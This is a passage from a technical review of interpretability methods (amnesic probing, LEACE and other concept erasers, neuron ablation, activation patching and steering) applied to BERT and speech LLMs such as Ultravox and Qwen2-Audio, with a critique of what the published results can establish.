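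### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property from its hidden states should make it worse at the task. If the removal has little or no effect, the property contributes little to how the model does the task.

They tried this on BERT, a text model that predicts words from their context. They removed one grammatical property from the hidden states of its last layer, then passed the edited states to the output layer, which predicted the word at each position. BERT's input was the whole sentence, so it only had to reproduce the words it was given. Without editing, it got 94 percent of them right. In the table, a direction is one dimension removed from the hidden states, and all other numbers are percentages.

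| Property | Probe accuracy | Always the most common label | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
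| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Any edit can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions as a control, shown in the last column. Erasing the 12 parts of speech caused a 32-point drop, while random removal caused a drop of only 4 points, so the number of directions removed cannot explain the loss. The control is not very informative for dependency labels, because BERT's hidden states have just 768 dimensions and removing 738 of them at random destroys nearly all the information in them.

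A second control tests whether the erasure removed more than the intended property. The researchers attached the correct labels to the edited states and trained the output layer to use them. Accuracy returned to 97 percent for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74 percent for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels must have removed other information as well.

The main finding is that erasing phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy at all, even though probes detected them about 25 points better than a constant answer would. A property can therefore be decodable at a layer without affecting the output computed from that layer.

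Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy does not correlate with its importance (a rank correlation of about .09). That result depends on comparing raw accuracies. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but it is only 7 points more accurate than always giving the same answer. Ranking the six properties by that margin instead gives a correlation of .77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation.

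### Three ways to erase a feature

Elazar and colleagues erased properties by iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes the directions the classifier uses from every hidden state. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always giving the same answer. Each round removes about as many directions as there are labels, which is why the totals are so large.

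For each label, mean projection takes the difference between the average hidden state for that label and the average for all other labels. It then removes these directions in one step, without needing a classifier.

The third method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a label, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. A linear probe can do no better than a constant answer exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every label, or equivalently when the hidden state x has zero covariance with the label z. Let μ be the mean of x, Σ its covariance matrix and Σ_xz its covariance with z. The edited state is

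r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W is the pseudoinverse of Σ^(1/2). It rescales the hidden states so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_xz. For a label with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction.

LEACE and mean projection can both remove a label but change the hidden state by different amounts. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates, (b + z, b), where z is the label and b is background information that the model needs. Let b and z be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. LEACE subtracts the difference between the coordinates, which is z, from the first coordinate and returns (b, b), a mean squared change of 1. Mean projection also removes z, but it deletes the whole first coordinate, because the averages for different labels differ only there. It returns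 (0, b), a mean squared change of 2.

Iterative nullspace projection does worse here. The best linear classifier for z subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Removing that direction leaves (b + z/2, b + z/2), which still correlates with z, so the method needs a second round, which leaves (0, 0) and removes the background information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT got right after each erasure, with the percentage after removing the same number of random directions in parentheses. With nothing removed, BERT got 94.1% right.

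| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 kinds | Part of speech, 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With iterative nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than the erasure in two of three cases, so those two erasures provide no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the other methods, the erasure always did more damage than the control, and attaching the correct labels restored accuracy to about 97 percent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. Their results come from single runs on one text model.

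The control was unfair to iterative nullspace projection because it removed more dimensions than the method did. For dependency labels, the method removed 779 directions, more than the 768 dimensions available, because the directions from its classifiers overlap. Random directions almost never do, so the control left nothing. In a version of the experiment with hidden words, removing 900 directions lowered the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 440. A fair control would lower it by 440 too. Even so, this method's erasures left BERT barely working in two of three cases, so it would be hard to learn anything from them.

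### Does a speech LLM answer like a cascade?

Billa applied LEACE to speech LLMs as part of a larger study of whether they behave like cascades. Two systems can have the same accuracy and still get different items right, so Billa compared answers item by item with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two systems agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each system gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

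When classifying AG News items by topic, Ultravox and its matched cascade, which uses the same language model, had a kappa of .93. With four equally common topics, they therefore agreed on about 95 percent of items. If each were right 84 percent of the time and their errors were independent, kappa would be about .62. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random errors. In 81 percent of these shared errors, the words had come through correctly, so the errors came from the language model's reasoning.

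Agreement looks lower when the language models don't match. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, kappa was .65 for a cascade with a different language model and .78 for the matched cascade.

Agreement was lower on tasks where delivery can matter, at .52 on emotion in MELD and .55 on sarcasm in MUStARD. Ultravox scored 39.8 percent on MELD, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8 percent from the transcript, so the lower agreement does not show that Ultravox benefits from the voice. For Qwen2-Audio, kappa on sarcasm was .05, but its accuracy on that two-way task was 52.8 percent, and a model that is close to guessing will have a kappa near zero with almost any other system.

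Billa then tested whether the text that emerges inside Ultravox is enough to produce its answers. The test, called an implicit cascade, gives a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B the same question and the words that the logit lens decodes at the audio positions in layer 31.

| Task | Kappa, Ultravox and implicit cascade | Kappa, Ultravox and Whisper cascade | Accuracy, implicit cascade | Accuracy, Ultravox |
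|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (AG News) | .943 | .933 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | .141 | .737 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | .253 | .800 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion (MELD) | .154 | .556 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

The text is enough to identify topics, which takes only a few keywords. The implicit cascade performs at chance on sentiment, which has two possible answers, probably because the garbled text often lacks a crucial "not".

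Even for topics, similar behavior by the two systems would not show that the text at the audio positions is causal for the prediction, as Billa argues it would. The keywords would lead any competent reader to the same topic, whether or not Ultravox relies on them. Layer 31 is also so late in the 32-layer decoder that at most one later layer could use this text from the audio positions. If spoken words determine the answer, they must do so largely through their representations in earlier layers.

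The result for emotion is also ambiguous. Billa expected the implicit cascade to fail on MELD because recognizing emotion requires vocal cues that text doesn't contain. But ordinary cascades do better on MELD than Ultravox does, so the implicit cascade's low score probably reflects bad text more than missing vocal cues.

### Erasing the text

Billa fitted LEACE to hidden states at nine layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and applied all nine erasers at once. Three versions target text, and their labels are respectively the first word of the utterance (159 different words), the character that a CTC probe assigns to each position, and the count of each character. The acoustic version targets pitch and energy, which probes could still partly decode from the last layer. As a control, Billa removed a random 159-dimensional subspace. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 items,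 or on 690 for sarcasm.

| What Billa erased | Dimensions | Topic | Sentiment | Everyday knowledge | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox: nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 | 57.2 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| CTC characters | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 | 53.2 |
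| Random subspace | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio: nothing | 0 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTC characters | 49 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Character counts | 48 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 15.5 |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 | 25.5 | 50.0 |
| Random subspace | 159 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 50.0 |
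| Random guessing | | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 | 50 |

Erasing a random subspace of the same size does far less damage, so Billa concludes that the text directions are causally necessary. But losing the text information would not by itself explain why Ultravox got none of 1,000 items right. If the model had lost all information about the spoken words and still picked one of the two sentiments, it would have been right about half the time, so it had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

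Billa applied the erasers on every pass through the model, including the passes that generate the answer. The erasers may therefore have damaged Ultravox's ability to read the written question and to produce words at all. A text-only language model might fail just as badly after the same edits. One could test whether the spoken words matter by editing only the audio positions and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers.

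Some details of the procedure could also have contributed to the collapse. Billa left the mean μ out of the erasers because including it made the models break down while generating text. The edit is then x − Ax, where A = W⁺PW, which shifts every hidden state by the constant vector −Aμ relative to LEACE's r(x). Linear probes still fail on the result, but the edit is no longer the smallest possible. Belrose and colleagues warn in *LEACE* that erasure can also lengthen the hidden vectors enough to break a model's output.

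Erasing CTC characters reduced Qwen2-Audio's scores to zero on four tasks, but Ultravox still scored 63.8 percent on sentiment. Billa attributes this difference to the CTC probe, which can recover few characters from Ultravox's hidden states, because an eraser can remove only the information its probe can recover. The same limit applies to erasing acoustic features such as pitch, which linear probes recover only weakly from Ultravox.

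### Are pitch and loudness unused?

Billa describes acoustic information as "available but largely unused" because erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 points on sarcasm. Qwen2-Audio lost 18.0 points on emotion, and Billa thinks it partly uses the sound, but neither conclusion is secure.

Neither model was far above chance on sarcasm before the erasure, so accuracy had little room to fall. Qwen2-Audio started at 52.8 percent, which is within sampling error of chance on 690 clips, and fell to exactly 50 percent. Ultravox started 7.2 points above chance and lost 4.0 of them, which is more than half of its margin but only about 28 clips.

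Accuracy on emotion is hard to interpret because one label is so common. About 48 percent of MELD's test utterances are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would beat both models' unedited scores. A model that scores below that level may still be sensitive to emotion, but its accuracy depends heavily on how often it predicts "neutral". An erasure could make the model worse at telling emotions apart but also make it predict "neutral" more often, and the two effects on accuracy could cancel out. The 3.1-point drop is also imprecise. If we treat the scores before and after erasure as independent samples, the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 1-point gain. The real range is probably narrower because both scores come from the same clips.

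Ultravox lost much more on tasks that depend only on words, dropping 12.9 points on topics, 15.7 on sentiment and 19.6 on everyday knowledge. Billa suggests that the eraser may have picked up artifacts of the synthetic voices in these recordings. That might explain why it removed the wrong directions, but artifacts should be no more useful than pitch for identifying a topic, so the edit must have disrupted something else. Acoustic erasure changed the CTC probe's score by less than .03 in Ultravox, so the edit did not disrupt the text in the form that probe reads. One possible cause of the losses is the shift from leaving out the mean.

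The random control is not a fair comparison because it removes 159 dimensions, while the acoustic eraser removes only two. On emotion, the control caused a larger loss than the eraser in both models (21.9 points against 3.1 in Ultravox, and 24.4 against 18.0 in Qwen2-Audio). Under the rule that Elazar and colleagues used, this would be no evidence that the models use the erased information, but that rule depends on the control removing the same number of dimensions as the eraser. Removing two random dimensions out of 4,096 would probably change very little. If so, the 18-point loss in Qwen2-Audio is a large effect for such a small edit.

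Even then, the cause might not be pitch or loudness. In Qwen2-Audio, the acoustic eraser also lowered the CTC probe's score by up to .25, so it removed some of the text. But Qwen2-Audio lost only 4 to 7 points on the tasks that depend on words, so the lost text could be the cause only if it hurt emotion much more than anything else. That is possible, since the random control also hurt emotion most. Billa warns that emotion scores seem sensitive to any disturbance.

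The experiment also covers only two acoustic properties. It did not erase speech rate, voice quality or the shape of the pitch curve, all of which can convey emotion. *From Speech to Editable Concepts* (2026) describes models that predict emotion from named acoustic properties. On CREMA-D, removing any one of five properties from the input of a model based on Qwen2.5 lowered its macro-F1 by 2.5 to 6.3 points, with the largest loss from removing speech rate. The importance of each property varied by corpus. These edits changed the input of a specially trained predictor, not the hidden states of a speech LLM, but they show that a small effect of pitch on MELD need not hold for other properties or recordings.

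The erasures do not show whether Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio uses pitch or loudness. A better test would use speech with the same words across emotions and compare the erasure with removing two random dimensions.

### Switching off the neurons for one emotion

Removing individual neurons has had clearer effects. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) used only recordings that the model had classified correctly to find decoder neurons that are active more often for one emotion than for others. They then set 0.5 percent of the neurons to zero and tested the model on new recordings from three corpora, including MELD. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for neurons selected by the difference between how often they are active for their most frequent emotion and for the second most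 frequent.

| Model | The neurons' own emotion | Other emotions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

Comparing with other emotions is a stronger control than comparing with random neurons. When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the neurons that were most active for an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3 lost about 35 points on every emotion. These neurons therefore matter for the task in general, which a comparison with random neurons alone would not have shown.

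A drop in accuracy confined to one emotion suggests that the decoder has components specific to that emotion and that its answers depend on them, but it does not show that the information came from the voice. The words in these corpora vary with the emotion, so the neurons may respond to the words instead. Repeating the experiment on sentences with matched wording would address this problem. The neurons might also act late in the process, making the model more likely to answer "angry" regardless of the audio. Switching them off would then lower accuracy on angry clips and slightly raise it on others, which is the pattern in the table. Comparing the probability of "angry" across clips, instead of counting answers, would help test this explanation.

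### What a null result and a drop can establish

When erasing a feature doesn't change the answer, the model may still be using a part of the feature that the eraser missed. LEACE makes the average hidden state equal for all labels, but the hidden states can still differ between labels in other ways. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for quiet speech and is 1 or −1 equally often for loud speech. Both averages are 0, so no linear probe can separate the two, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. A decoder's nonlinear layers could do something similar.

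Later layers can also make a feature linearly readable again. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the erased layer was one of the first seven, but 17 to 46 points when it was deeper. Billa erased at nine layers at once to prevent such recovery, but this leaves gaps of about four layers in which a model could rebuild a feature and use it. Belrose and colleagues add in *LEACE* that erasers fitted to an unedited model may not erase fully when applied at all layers together, because each edit changes the input to later layers. Billa reports how acoustic erasure affected the text probe but not whether pitch and energy were still readable afterward.

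A null result also applies only to the layer that was edited. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference when the words were visible, but erasing them from middle layers lowered accuracy when the words were hidden. If the words convey the same emotion as the voice, a model can use both and still answer correctly after one is erased.

If the eraser was shown to work, the unedited model scored well above chance, and the model could not have got the answer from the words alone, then a null result supports only the claim that the model did not need the linearly readable part of the feature, at those layers, for that answer. No erasure of a speech-specific feature in Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio yet meets these conditions.

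A drop in performance after erasure means that the output depends on something the edit changed. It is evidence that the output depends on the feature itself if the drop is larger than the one from removing the same number of random dimensions, if restoring the correct labels reverses it, and if tasks that do not need the feature are unaffected. Acoustic erasure in Ultravox does not meet the last condition, because it also affects tasks that do not need acoustic features.

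Correlated features can still mislead. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the problem is unavoidable when the erased label Z is associated with the label W that the model has to predict. Suppose that among recordings with the same W, the average edited state does not depend on Z. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages for W = 1 and W = 0. The averages for Z = 1 and Z = 0 then differ by

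[P(W=1|Z=1) − P(W=1|Z=0)] · (m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. The first factor is not zero, because the labels are associated, so m₁ must equal m₀. A linear probe can then no longer detect W either. An eraser like LEACE must therefore either remove the linear information about the task or leave Z linearly readable among recordings with the same task label. He and colleagues found such remaining information in all four image models they tested, on 85 pairs of face attributes.

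In speech, Z might be loudness and W anger. If angry speakers in a corpus are loud and use angry words, erasing loudness can remove part of what the model learned from the words. The model's accuracy on anger would then fall even if it had never used loudness.

An edited state may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, make this point about grammatical number in BERT. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a hidden state in which its number is missing. They measured how completely an edit worked by giving the edited states to separately trained probes, which should favor neither singular nor plural after a perfect erasure. On a scale from 0 to 1, iterative nullspace projection scored .33 and a newer erasure method scored .30. Some of the shortfall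 may arise because the probes were not trained on such states. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to change singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00.

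## Does adding or swapping a speech feature change the answer?

In all four speech LLMs that Peng and Nuchged edited, moving a late hidden state toward "question" or "angry" made the model more likely to give that answer. The edits show that intonation and emotion can be controlled in these models, but they are weaker evidence about whether the unedited models use those features. Peng and Nuchged edited layers close to the output, which they had picked because the output layer could already read the feature there.

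DeSTA2.5-Audio is the hardest case to interpret. It answered "statement" to every spoken question, yet some of the edits suggest that intonation greatly changes the probabilities it gives the two answers.

### Two ways to edit a hidden state

Direction injection adds a vector that stands for a feature. For intonation, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on many questions and statements, and save the hidden state at one layer and at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins.
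2. Average the states for questions (μ₊) and for statements (μ₋), and take the difference, d = μ₊ − μ₋.
3. Run the model on a new clip up to that layer, replace the hidden state h at the last position with h + αd, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Measure how the answer changes for different values of α.

With α = 1, the edit moves the average statement to the average question.

Activation patching replaces the hidden state with one from another recording.

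1. Choose two clips in which the same speaker says the same words with opposite labels.
2. Run the model on one clip, the donor, and save its hidden state at the chosen layer and position.
3. Run the model on the other clip, the recipient, overwrite its hidden state with the donor's, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Measure the change, then exchange the roles of the two clips.

Peng and Nuchged measured both kinds of edit by the log-odds of the answer, log(p(question)/p(statement)), which is above zero when the model gives "question" the higher probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this kind of measure over counting answers, because an edit can have a real effect without changing the answer. It also warns that an edit that merely damages the model will raise the log-odds of an answer the model had given a low probability.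 Patching in both directions guards against this, because damage might push the model away from "statement" but would do so whichever clip was the donor.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A model that mistakes a question for a statement may have gone wrong at any of three stages. Peng and Nuchged call the error a perception failure if the encoder or projector loses the feature, an interpretation failure if the decoder represents the wrong category, and underuse if the decoder represents the right category but the answer does not fully reflect it. They examined the encoder and projector with linear probes, the decoder with the logit lens, and the answers with prompts.

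To find out how much the sound contributes to the answers, they compared three inputs. The baseline is the transcript alone. The reference is the transcript with the label spelled out, for example "(asking a question)". The third input is the recording. Recovery is then

R = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

For intonation, each term in R is the model's recall on questions, meaning the share of questions it identifies as questions. For emotion, each term is recall averaged over four emotions. On ESD, another corpus of acted emotions, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 20.7 percent from the transcript, 68.0 percent from the recording and 99.1 percent with the label written out, so R is (68.0 − 20.7)/(99.1 − 20.7), or 60 percent.

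A result counts as underuse if the recording scores below the reference even though the logit lens separates the categories well (AUC of at least .75). It counts as a partial interpretation failure if the AUC is .65 or less. The table gives the recovery and the verdict for each model and corpus.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intonation (IViE) | 36%, underuse | 31%, underuse | 30%, underuse | 0%, complete underuse |
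| Emotion (CREMA-D) | 48%, underuse | 23%, perception failure | 92%, close to the reference | excluded |
| Emotion (VESUS) | 24%, partial interpretation failure | 16%, perception failure | 43%, underuse | 59%, underuse |

Seven of the eleven results count as underuse, including all four for intonation. Some of the verdicts are less secure than the table suggests.

Phi-4-Multimodal's perception failure on CREMA-D conflicts with another of Peng and Nuchged's measurements. At the projector, their probe was slightly less accurate on the trained network (54 percent) than on a random one (60 percent). However, a linear probe of a late decoder state extracted .93 of a possible 2 bits about the emotion. The decoder receives the sound only through the projector, so the projector's output must have contained that information. The projector probe may have missed it because it used an average over time.

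The conclusion about DeSTA2.5-Audio on VESUS has a different problem. The logit lens reached its highest AUC (.81) at layer 32, the last layer of the decoder, where the lens gives the model's own output scores. The gap is therefore between two ways of scoring the same output, a ranking (AUC) and a count of correct answers, rather than between a hidden state and an answer.

A recording may also be unable to match the reference, because a written label is unambiguous and a voice often isn't. In the three models other than DeSTA2.5-Audio, the AUC for intonation corresponds to an accuracy of only about 74 percent, even with the best threshold. If the baseline is 0 and the reference is 100 percent, a model that made full use of its internal score would recover about 74 percent, so part of the shortfall comes from a weak representation.

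Audio Flamingo 3 more clearly underuses emotion information on VESUS. A linear probe extracted 1.55 of 2 bits about the emotion from a late hidden state, leaving little uncertainty, but the model's average recall was only 57 percent.

### How far the edits moved the answers

For the edits, Peng and Nuchged split emotion into two contrasts, happy against sad and angry against neutral. Together with intonation, these give 18 combinations of model and contrast, excluding DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D. They computed d from 70 percent of the clips and tested the edit on the rest.

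Injection raised the log-odds of the intended answer in all 18 combinations. The rise per unit of α ranged from .29 for DeSTA2.5-Audio on intonation to 3.20 for Audio Flamingo 3 on happy versus sad speech in CREMA-D. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In 15 combinations, the model recognized every clip of the intended category at some α up to 8. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 36.6 percent of the angry clips in CREMA-D without injection and all of them at α = 2.

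All 36 shifts from patching were also in the expected direction. On VESUS, the shifts were largest in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio (3.3 to 5.2 in log-odds) and smallest in Phi-4-Multimodal (at most 0.6).

Peng and Nuchged made a third kind of edit with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one for each model, with 24,576 to 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each contrast, they ranked the features by their estimated effect on the answer's log-odds and kept the smallest set that accounted for 95 percent of the total, which came to between 33 and 102 features. Shifting only those features toward their average for the intended category raised recall to 99 percent or more in 17 of the 18 combinations.

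This success partly follows from selecting the features for their effect on the answer. Their correlations with acoustic measurements are more informative, because those measurements were not used in the selection. On CREMA-D, the top features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 correlated with loudness measures at up to .73 and .58 in absolute value. For intonation, the correlations with the slope of the pitch curve were at most about .3, so those features respond to something more complicated than a steady rise, or to something other than pitch.

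The intonation results show how the three kinds of edit compare. Recall is the percentage of questions recognized, and the patching rows give changes in log-odds.

| Intonation (IViE) | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, no edit | 13.8 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 0 |
| Recall, injection with α = 1 | 73.8 | 9.2 | 69.2 | 0 |
| Recall, injection with α = 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
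| Slope of injection | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.26 | 0.29 |
| Patching a question into a statement | +1.15 | +1.69 | +1.59 | +7.15 |
| Patching a statement into a question | −1.15 | −1.80 | −1.64 | −7.60 |
| Recall, autoencoder without a shift | 46.5 | 1.4 | 63.4 | 2.8 |
| Recall, sparse edit with α = 1 | 74.6 | 2.8 | 77.5 | 100 |

Passing the hidden state through the autoencoder without shifting any feature seems to have raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recall from 13.8 to 46.5 percent, although the two figures come from different sets of test clips. The autoencoder only approximates the original state and adds no information about intonation. If a slightly inaccurate copy can triple recall, many questions must lie just below the threshold at which the model would output "question".

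### When every question falls below the threshold

A model can separate questions from statements perfectly and still never answer "question". Suppose that it assigns these log-odds to four clips:

| Clip | Log-odds | After adding 5 | After adding 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | −10 | −5 | 1 |
| Statement 2 | −9 | −4 | 2 |
| Question 1 | −3 | 2 | 8 |
| Question 2 | −2 | 3 | 9 |

Each question scores above each statement in all three columns, so the AUC is always 1. With nothing added, all four scores are below zero, so the model always answers "statement" and its recall for questions is 0. Adding 5 to every score makes all four answers correct. Adding 11 makes the model always answer "question", so its answers again don't distinguish questions from statements, but recall stays at 100 percent.

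This example shows a weakness in the recovery measure for intonation. With a baseline of 0 and a reference of 100 percent, the model recovers 0 percent at first and 100 percent when either 5 or 11 is added. Recall for questions can rise just because the model answers "question" more often, whatever the cause. The emotion measure avoids this flaw, because a model that always names the same emotion gets an average recall of 25 percent.

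Direction injection has roughly the effect shown in the second and third columns. It adds the same vector to the hidden state of every clip and, to the extent that the remaining layers respond linearly, adds the same number to every score. Such an edit can only move the point at which the answer flips, so it cannot make a model better at telling questions from statements. As expected, Peng and Nuchged found that at the values of α needed for full recall, some clips of the other category also flipped. They describe the result as a directional bias rather than a selective recovery of the right answer, but their tables give recall only for the intended category, so the number of new errors is unclear.

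In Qwen2.5-Omni, the edit at α = 1 moves the average statement to the average question. If the two categories are otherwise distributed alike, the model should call edited statements "question" about as often as it did unedited questions, which is 14 percent of the time. With the edit, it would then classify about 74 percent of questions and 86 percent of statements correctly, or 80 percent overall. Without the edit, its accuracy was at most 57 percent, because it missed 86 percent of the questions. Applying the same push to every clip, worth a factor of about four in the odds, would thus account for a large improvement. On this estimate, much of what counts as underuse in Qwen2.5-Omni is due to a misplaced decision threshold.

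A misplaced threshold still gives wrong answers to a user who asks whether somebody has asked a question, but the remedy differs from that for a feature that never reaches the output. To tell the two problems apart, one would compute the AUC from the model's final log-odds, choose a threshold on some of the clips and measure accuracy on the others. If accuracy then matched the accuracy achievable from the hidden states, the threshold would explain the gap.

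### DeSTA2.5-Audio's answers to spoken questions

DeSTA2.5-Audio resembles the four-clip example, with a logit-lens AUC of 1.00 and a recall of 0 for questions.

The patching results suggest that the model's output scores also differ with intonation. Patching the last position at the final layer would make the recipient give the donor's output, because that hidden state alone determines the answer. The shift would then equal the difference between the model's log-odds for the two unedited clips, and it would reverse exactly if the clips exchanged roles. The near-symmetry of the shifts is therefore mostly arithmetic. The equality is only approximate because Peng and Nuchged intervene slightly earlier (at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, and at layer 29 of 32 for the sparse edits in DeSTA2.5-Audio), and the remaining layers can still use information from the recipient's other positions.

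Even so, shifts of +7.15 and −7.60 suggest that the unedited model's log-odds of "question" are about 7 higher for a spoken question than for the same words spoken as a statement, which would make the odds about a thousand times higher. If so, DeSTA2.5-Audio uses intonation when the specified output is the probability of each answer, but not when it is the one-word answer. The model can also receive a transcript along with the sound, and punctuation in that transcript might contribute to the difference in log-odds.

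Injection had much less effect in DeSTA2.5-Audio than expected from the patching result. If the remaining layers respond roughly linearly, injecting d at α = 1 should shift the log-odds by about as much as patching does on average. For intonation, the two shifts are close in the other three models, but in DeSTA2.5-Audio patching moved the log-odds by more than 7 and injection by .29, about 25 times less. The sparse edit, which also adds a difference between class averages, brought recall to 100 percent at α = 1, while injection left it at zero even at α = 8.

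Peng and Nuchged attribute the failed injection to the small slope and the model's strong preference for "statement", but they do not explain why the slope is so small. Noise is unlikely to be the reason, because the confidence interval is narrow (.28 to .30). The edits may have differed in layer or prompt, or the response may be strongly nonlinear. Running all three edits at the same layer, with the same prompts and clips, would distinguish these explanations. Until then, the claim that DeSTA2.5-Audio completely underuses intonation depends on counting its one-word answers.

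### Editing a layer that the output layer can already read

Peng and Nuchged chose to edit at or near the layer where the logit lens separates the categories best. That choice makes a positive result likely in advance. Suppose for simplicity that each answer is a single token, and ignore the normalization before the output layer. Let u be the output layer's weights for "question" minus those for "statement". The lens score of a hidden state is u·h, so the average score for questions exceeds the average for statements by

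u·μ₊ − u·μ₋ = u·d

If the lens ranks questions above statements, u·d will normally be positive. Injecting αd at the last layer changes the log-odds of the answer by α(u·d), which is then also positive for positive α, so the injection result is not independent evidence.

The argument is no longer exact for edits made a few layers earlier. But each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an edit still reaches the model's output unless later layers cancel it. The 18 positive slopes add to the lens result by showing that the later layers don't cancel it. This counts against the idea that the model suppresses the feature in its final layers, but it doesn't show how the earlier layers treat the sound.

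The control experiments do not fill this gap. Patching the last position at layer 1 had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. At that depth, the last position probably contains little information from the audio, so the patch swaps two nearly identical vectors. Peng and Nuchged take the null result to show that swapping hidden states does not generally change answers. A stronger test would inject a random vector with the same norm as d at the same late layer, or patch between two clips with the same label.

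They also patched every position at the late layer at once, and the shifts became erratic. In Phi-4-Multimodal, patching a statement into a question raised the log-odds of "question" by 1.65 instead of lowering them. They conclude from this that the effect is specific to the last position. But if the two sequences had lined up, replacing all the hidden states at one layer would have reproduced the donor's output exactly, because the later layers would have received nothing from the recipient. The erratic results therefore suggest that the sequences were misaligned, perhaps because the clips differed in length, and cannot show where the model stores the feature.

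The size of the edits also matters. Recall for angry speech is measured on clips that are already angry, so at α = 1 the edit pushes the average clip as far beyond the average for angry speech as that average is from neutral speech. In the Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal contrasts for which Peng and Nuchged give lengths, d was 8 to 19 percent as long as a typical hidden state. At α = 8, the added vector was 61 to 150 percent as long. Only four of the 18 combinations reached full recall at α = 1, and in all four the unedited model already recognized more than 70 percent of the clips. The other successes required larger edits, which moved the hidden states further from those of normal speech. These successes show what the decoder can do when the feature is exaggerated, so controllability does not establish use.

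### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can even work through a part of the hidden state that plays no role in the unedited model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. It first computes three hidden values,

h = (x, 0, x)

and then the output

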